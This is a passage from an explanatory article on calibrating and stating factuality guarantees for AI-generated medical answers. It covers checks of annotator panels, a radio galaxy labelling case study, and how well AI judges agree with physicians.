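Coverage can also vary widely across the panel. With five specialists, 90% aggregated coverage could mean 98% for four of them and 58% for the fifth. The company should calculate coverage for each expert, and then for groups such as hospital doctors and general practitioners. If the fifth specialist also contradicts their own earlier labels, carelessness is a likely explanation. If the specialist is consistent and colleagues with the same training have similarly low coverage, the system is probably missing a school of thought.

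*The Ghost Annotator* offers another check, counting how often a model chooses a label that no annotator chose. In its content moderation data, the larger of the four models tested were more confident than the smaller ones when they chose such labels. All four also diverged consistently from some demographic groups of annotators. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and background probably affects people's views of offensive language more than their views of drug doses. Still, a model's confidence is poor evidence that any expert would agree with it.

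#### Later outcomes and planted errors

Only evidence from outside the panel can expose an error that all its members share. Suppose the panel accepts 90 of 100 filtered answers. Biopsies or later trials then contradict eight of those 90 and confirm one of the ten that the panel rejected. That makes 83% of the answers correct, so the panel's 90% approval rate was 7 points too high. A legal company can make the same check with questions that a court has since decided, as long as it judges each answer by the law on the day the system gave it. Cases with a known outcome are rarely a fair sample, so the 7-point gap may not apply to other cases.

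Where no outcomes exist, a company can test its panel by planting errors. It could take 50 true claims, change "lowers" to "raises" or swap one drug for another, and mix the altered claims into the panel's normal work. If the panel accepts ten of them, it misses about a fifth of such errors. It probably misses a larger share of the errors AI models make on their own, which tend to be less obvious.

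### A panel that hid its doubts

The study of radio galaxies by Walls and colleagues shows how a careful project can go wrong in a way most of these checks would miss. Radio galaxies shoot out jets of particles that glow at radio wavelengths. Astronomers sort them into two main classes. FRI galaxies are brightest near the centre, and FRII galaxies are brightest near the ends of their jets. A few hybrids look like FRI on one side and FRII on the other. New telescopes produce far more images than people can sort, so astronomers want an automatic classifier that also flags uncertain classifications.

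Walls and colleagues used Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which requires a label distribution for each image. Their dataset had only one label for each of its 1,256 images, so they asked 14 radio astronomers to label the images again on a website that showed each galaxy next to an infrared picture of the same patch of sky. Eight took part and gave 4,641 labels, an average of 3.7 per image. Counting the original labels as another annotator raised the average to 4.7, which is about what earlier medical studies had used. Only two of the eight astronomers labelled every image, but most of the eight agreed well with one another.

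Several of the astronomers then mentioned that they had chosen FRII when an image was too blurred to show the galaxy's shape. This was a sensible guess, because at great distances telescopes detect only the brightest galaxies, which are more often FRII, and a small blurred galaxy tends to look like two compact spots, as an FRII galaxy would. But because they guessed the same way, many blurred images got unanimous labels, as clear images did. On average, the panel agreed more on galaxies it voted FRII than on those it voted FRI.

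The method can detect ambiguity only when labels disagree. If all the labels for a blurred image are FRII, every label drawn for it is FRII too. The model had trained on the panel's majority votes, so it also tended towards FRII for such images, and the drawn labels got low scores. Low scores bring the threshold down and make the prediction sets smaller, so the system answers "FRII" where it should have answered "FRI or FRII".

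Walls and colleagues conclude that the habit may have violated the coverage guarantee. The guarantee still holds if it covers the label that one of these astronomers would give, because they would label new blurred images in the same way, but it could fail badly if it covers the galaxy's real class. Suppose a fifth of the images are so blurred that they are equally likely to be FRI or FRII, and the astronomers and the system call them all FRII. If the system's measured coverage is 90%, its predictions would include the real class only 80% of the time, because half of its apparent successes on the blurred images are wrong. The researchers can't measure the real gap because nobody can get a closer look at the galaxies.

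Some of the results suggested problems. At a target of 84%, nearly every prediction set had one label, but at 85% many had two or three. Walls and colleagues think this happened because the blurred images had almost identical scores, so the threshold passed them all at once, though the small dataset may also have contributed. The size of a prediction set correlated only weakly (0.30) with how much the astronomers disagreed about the image. The researchers chose a target of 87% after seeing how set sizes changed on the test images. With about 157 images each for calibration and testing, measured coverage at that target could range from 80% to 94% by chance.

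Testing on more images with the same panel would not have revealed the habit. Reporting contested cases separately would not have revealed it either, because the blurred images would have counted as agreed. But the dataset's creators had marked 404 of the images as "uncertain", and the classifier was right on 76% of the marked images in the test set, compared with 92% of the rest. An auditor could have asked the astronomers about the images that had this mark but unanimous labels.

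To prevent the problem, Walls and colleagues suggest asking annotators how confident they are and giving less weight to labels the annotators doubt. A company can also offer "I can't tell" as an option, and ask each annotator before the work starts what they do when they are unsure. Doctors who label AI answers could easily have a similar habit, such as accepting any plausible-sounding claim they have no time to look up, which would make the panel look unanimous on the claims its members knew least about.

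### AI models as judges

Physicians are expensive, so companies increasingly use an AI model as the judge. The usual evidence that this is acceptable comes from HealthBench, which compared verdicts from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with physicians' verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. HealthBench measured agreement with macro F1. For one verdict, such as "not met", F1 is twice the number of cases where both judges give that verdict, divided by the number where the model gives it plus the number where the physician gives it. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one.

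GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (October 2026) reported almost the same result, 0.707, on a sample of 3,000 cases. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the topic. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reported a smaller comparison based on 852 physician labels, in which AI judges scored about 0.67 and the physicians 0.73. So the models agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another, or slightly less well.

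That is a modest standard. The physicians' overall rates of approval and agreement imply that two of them would score about 0.69 against each other, the average of 0.86 for "met" and only 0.52 for "not met". When one physician finds a fault, the other finds it about half the time. An AI judge with a similar score may miss just as many faults, and the fault labels set the threshold of a factuality filter.

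Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared AI judges with physicians on five clinical tasks. They counted two scores as agreeing if they were within one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or within 10% of the maximum on other scales. The judges included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have stronger successors:

| Task | Physicians with each other | Best AI judge with physicians |
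|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses for difficult published cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Quality of consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude) |
| Diagnoses in an emergency department | 88% | 91% (Claude) |
| Step-by-step diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 68% (Gemini) |
| Treatment decisions | 95% | 84% (Claude) |

The comparison favours the AI judges because it uses the best one for each task, chosen after the results were known. A company has to choose beforehand, and can end up with a judge that agrees with physicians far less often. On step-by-step reasoning, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude.

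The three judges also scored the same answers differently, with averages of 74%, 59% and 57% for step-by-step reasoning. Claude gave the lowest scores of the three on the published cases and the highest on the emergency cases, so a company couldn't correct Claude's scores with one fixed adjustment and would have to check the judge again for every type of question.

Buckley and colleagues improved agreement with physicians by training a smaller open model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Agreement rose from 82% to 92% on the published cases and from 46% to 61% on step-by-step reasoning, and it matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks. They warn, however, that a judge trained this way inherits its panel's preferences and biases. If the panel is wrong about ulcers, the judge will repeat the error across thousands of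 answers, far more than the few dozen the panel scored.

They also propose that a company could use this weakness by training one judge on generalists' scores and another on specialists' scores, running both on the same large set of answers, and measuring how much coverage changes. This would make swapping panels much cheaper. But the two judges could also differ because each was trained on only a few examples, so the company should confirm any large gap with physicians.

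Before relying on an AI judge, a company needs a rule for accepting it. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians independently judged 159 answers. Each physician was scored against the other two, with a fourth deciding where those two disagreed. The AI judge passed if its macro F1 was no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. Comparing the judge with individual physicians is a good design, but the second criterion makes a poor judge more likely to pass when it is tested on fewer answers, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval. Requiring the bottom of the interval to be above a minimum fixed in advance would instead give companies a reason to test on more answers.

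#### Whether AI judges reproduce disagreement

A company that calibrates to the spread of expert opinion needs the judge to predict how experts would divide, which is harder than predicting the majority. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They compared pairs of models built on the same base. One model in each pair had learned to reason by practising on problems with a single checkable answer, as many of today's strongest models do. When between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority, the reasoning model came closer to the human split than the other model in only 18% of comparisons.

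How the question was asked mattered even more. On the same divided items, asking a model directly what share of annotators would say yes gave better predictions in 98% of comparisons than asking it for a verdict ten times and counting the answers. Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt improved predictions for hate speech but worsened them for chatbot preferences. These results may not carry over to medicine or to newer models, but they suggest that a company can't get a label distribution by running one judge repeatedly, because ten identical verdicts may only show that the judge is consistent.

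#### What the guarantee then refers to

If an AI judge supplied the calibration labels, a 90% guarantee means that this version of the judge, with this prompt, would accept at least 90% of the filtered answers. The guarantee doesn't cover physicians' judgments, so the company should have physicians judge a random sample of the filtered answers. If they accept 255 of 300, physicians' approval is about 85% (95% confidence interval 81% to 89%), regardless of the judge's acceptance rate. A company that wants 90% approval from physicians can raise the judge's target and have physicians judge a fresh sample filtered at the new threshold. The AI judge is still useful because it makes a large calibration set affordable and saves physicians' time for the test.

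### Wording the guarantee

In medical research, the reference standard is the best available way to establish whether a patient has a condition. Readers of a diagnostic test report expect to learn which reference standard the researchers used, and a factuality guarantee should include the equivalent information. "90% guaranteed correct" leaves out who judged the answers, what they had to decide, which users and questions the calibration set represents, and when the company collected the labels. Any of these can change the figure or its meaning. The date matters because a ruling, a new trial or an update to the model can make old labels wrong.

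A buyer also needs the results of the checks, particularly the figure for contested cases and the share of empty answers. With invented numbers, the company that sold the hospital its blood-thinner advice could write:

> When a doctor at one of our four client hospitals asks version 3 of this system about preventing strokes, a heart specialist drawn at random from our panel would accept the whole filtered answer at least 90% of the time, on average over questions and calibration sets. The panel's 40 specialists practise in Britain and accepted an answer only if they would act on every claim in it, given the patient details in the question. An empty answer counts as accepted, and 6% of the answers in our test were empty. We set the threshold in June 2026 using 1,000 answers. In September 2026, 20 other specialists tested it on 500 new answers, and 91% of their verdicts were favourable. The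 figure was 98% where they had agreed about the unfiltered answer and 63% on the 100 answers where they had not. We have not compared the answers with what later happened to patients. This statement expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if we change the model or if the main treatment guidelines change.
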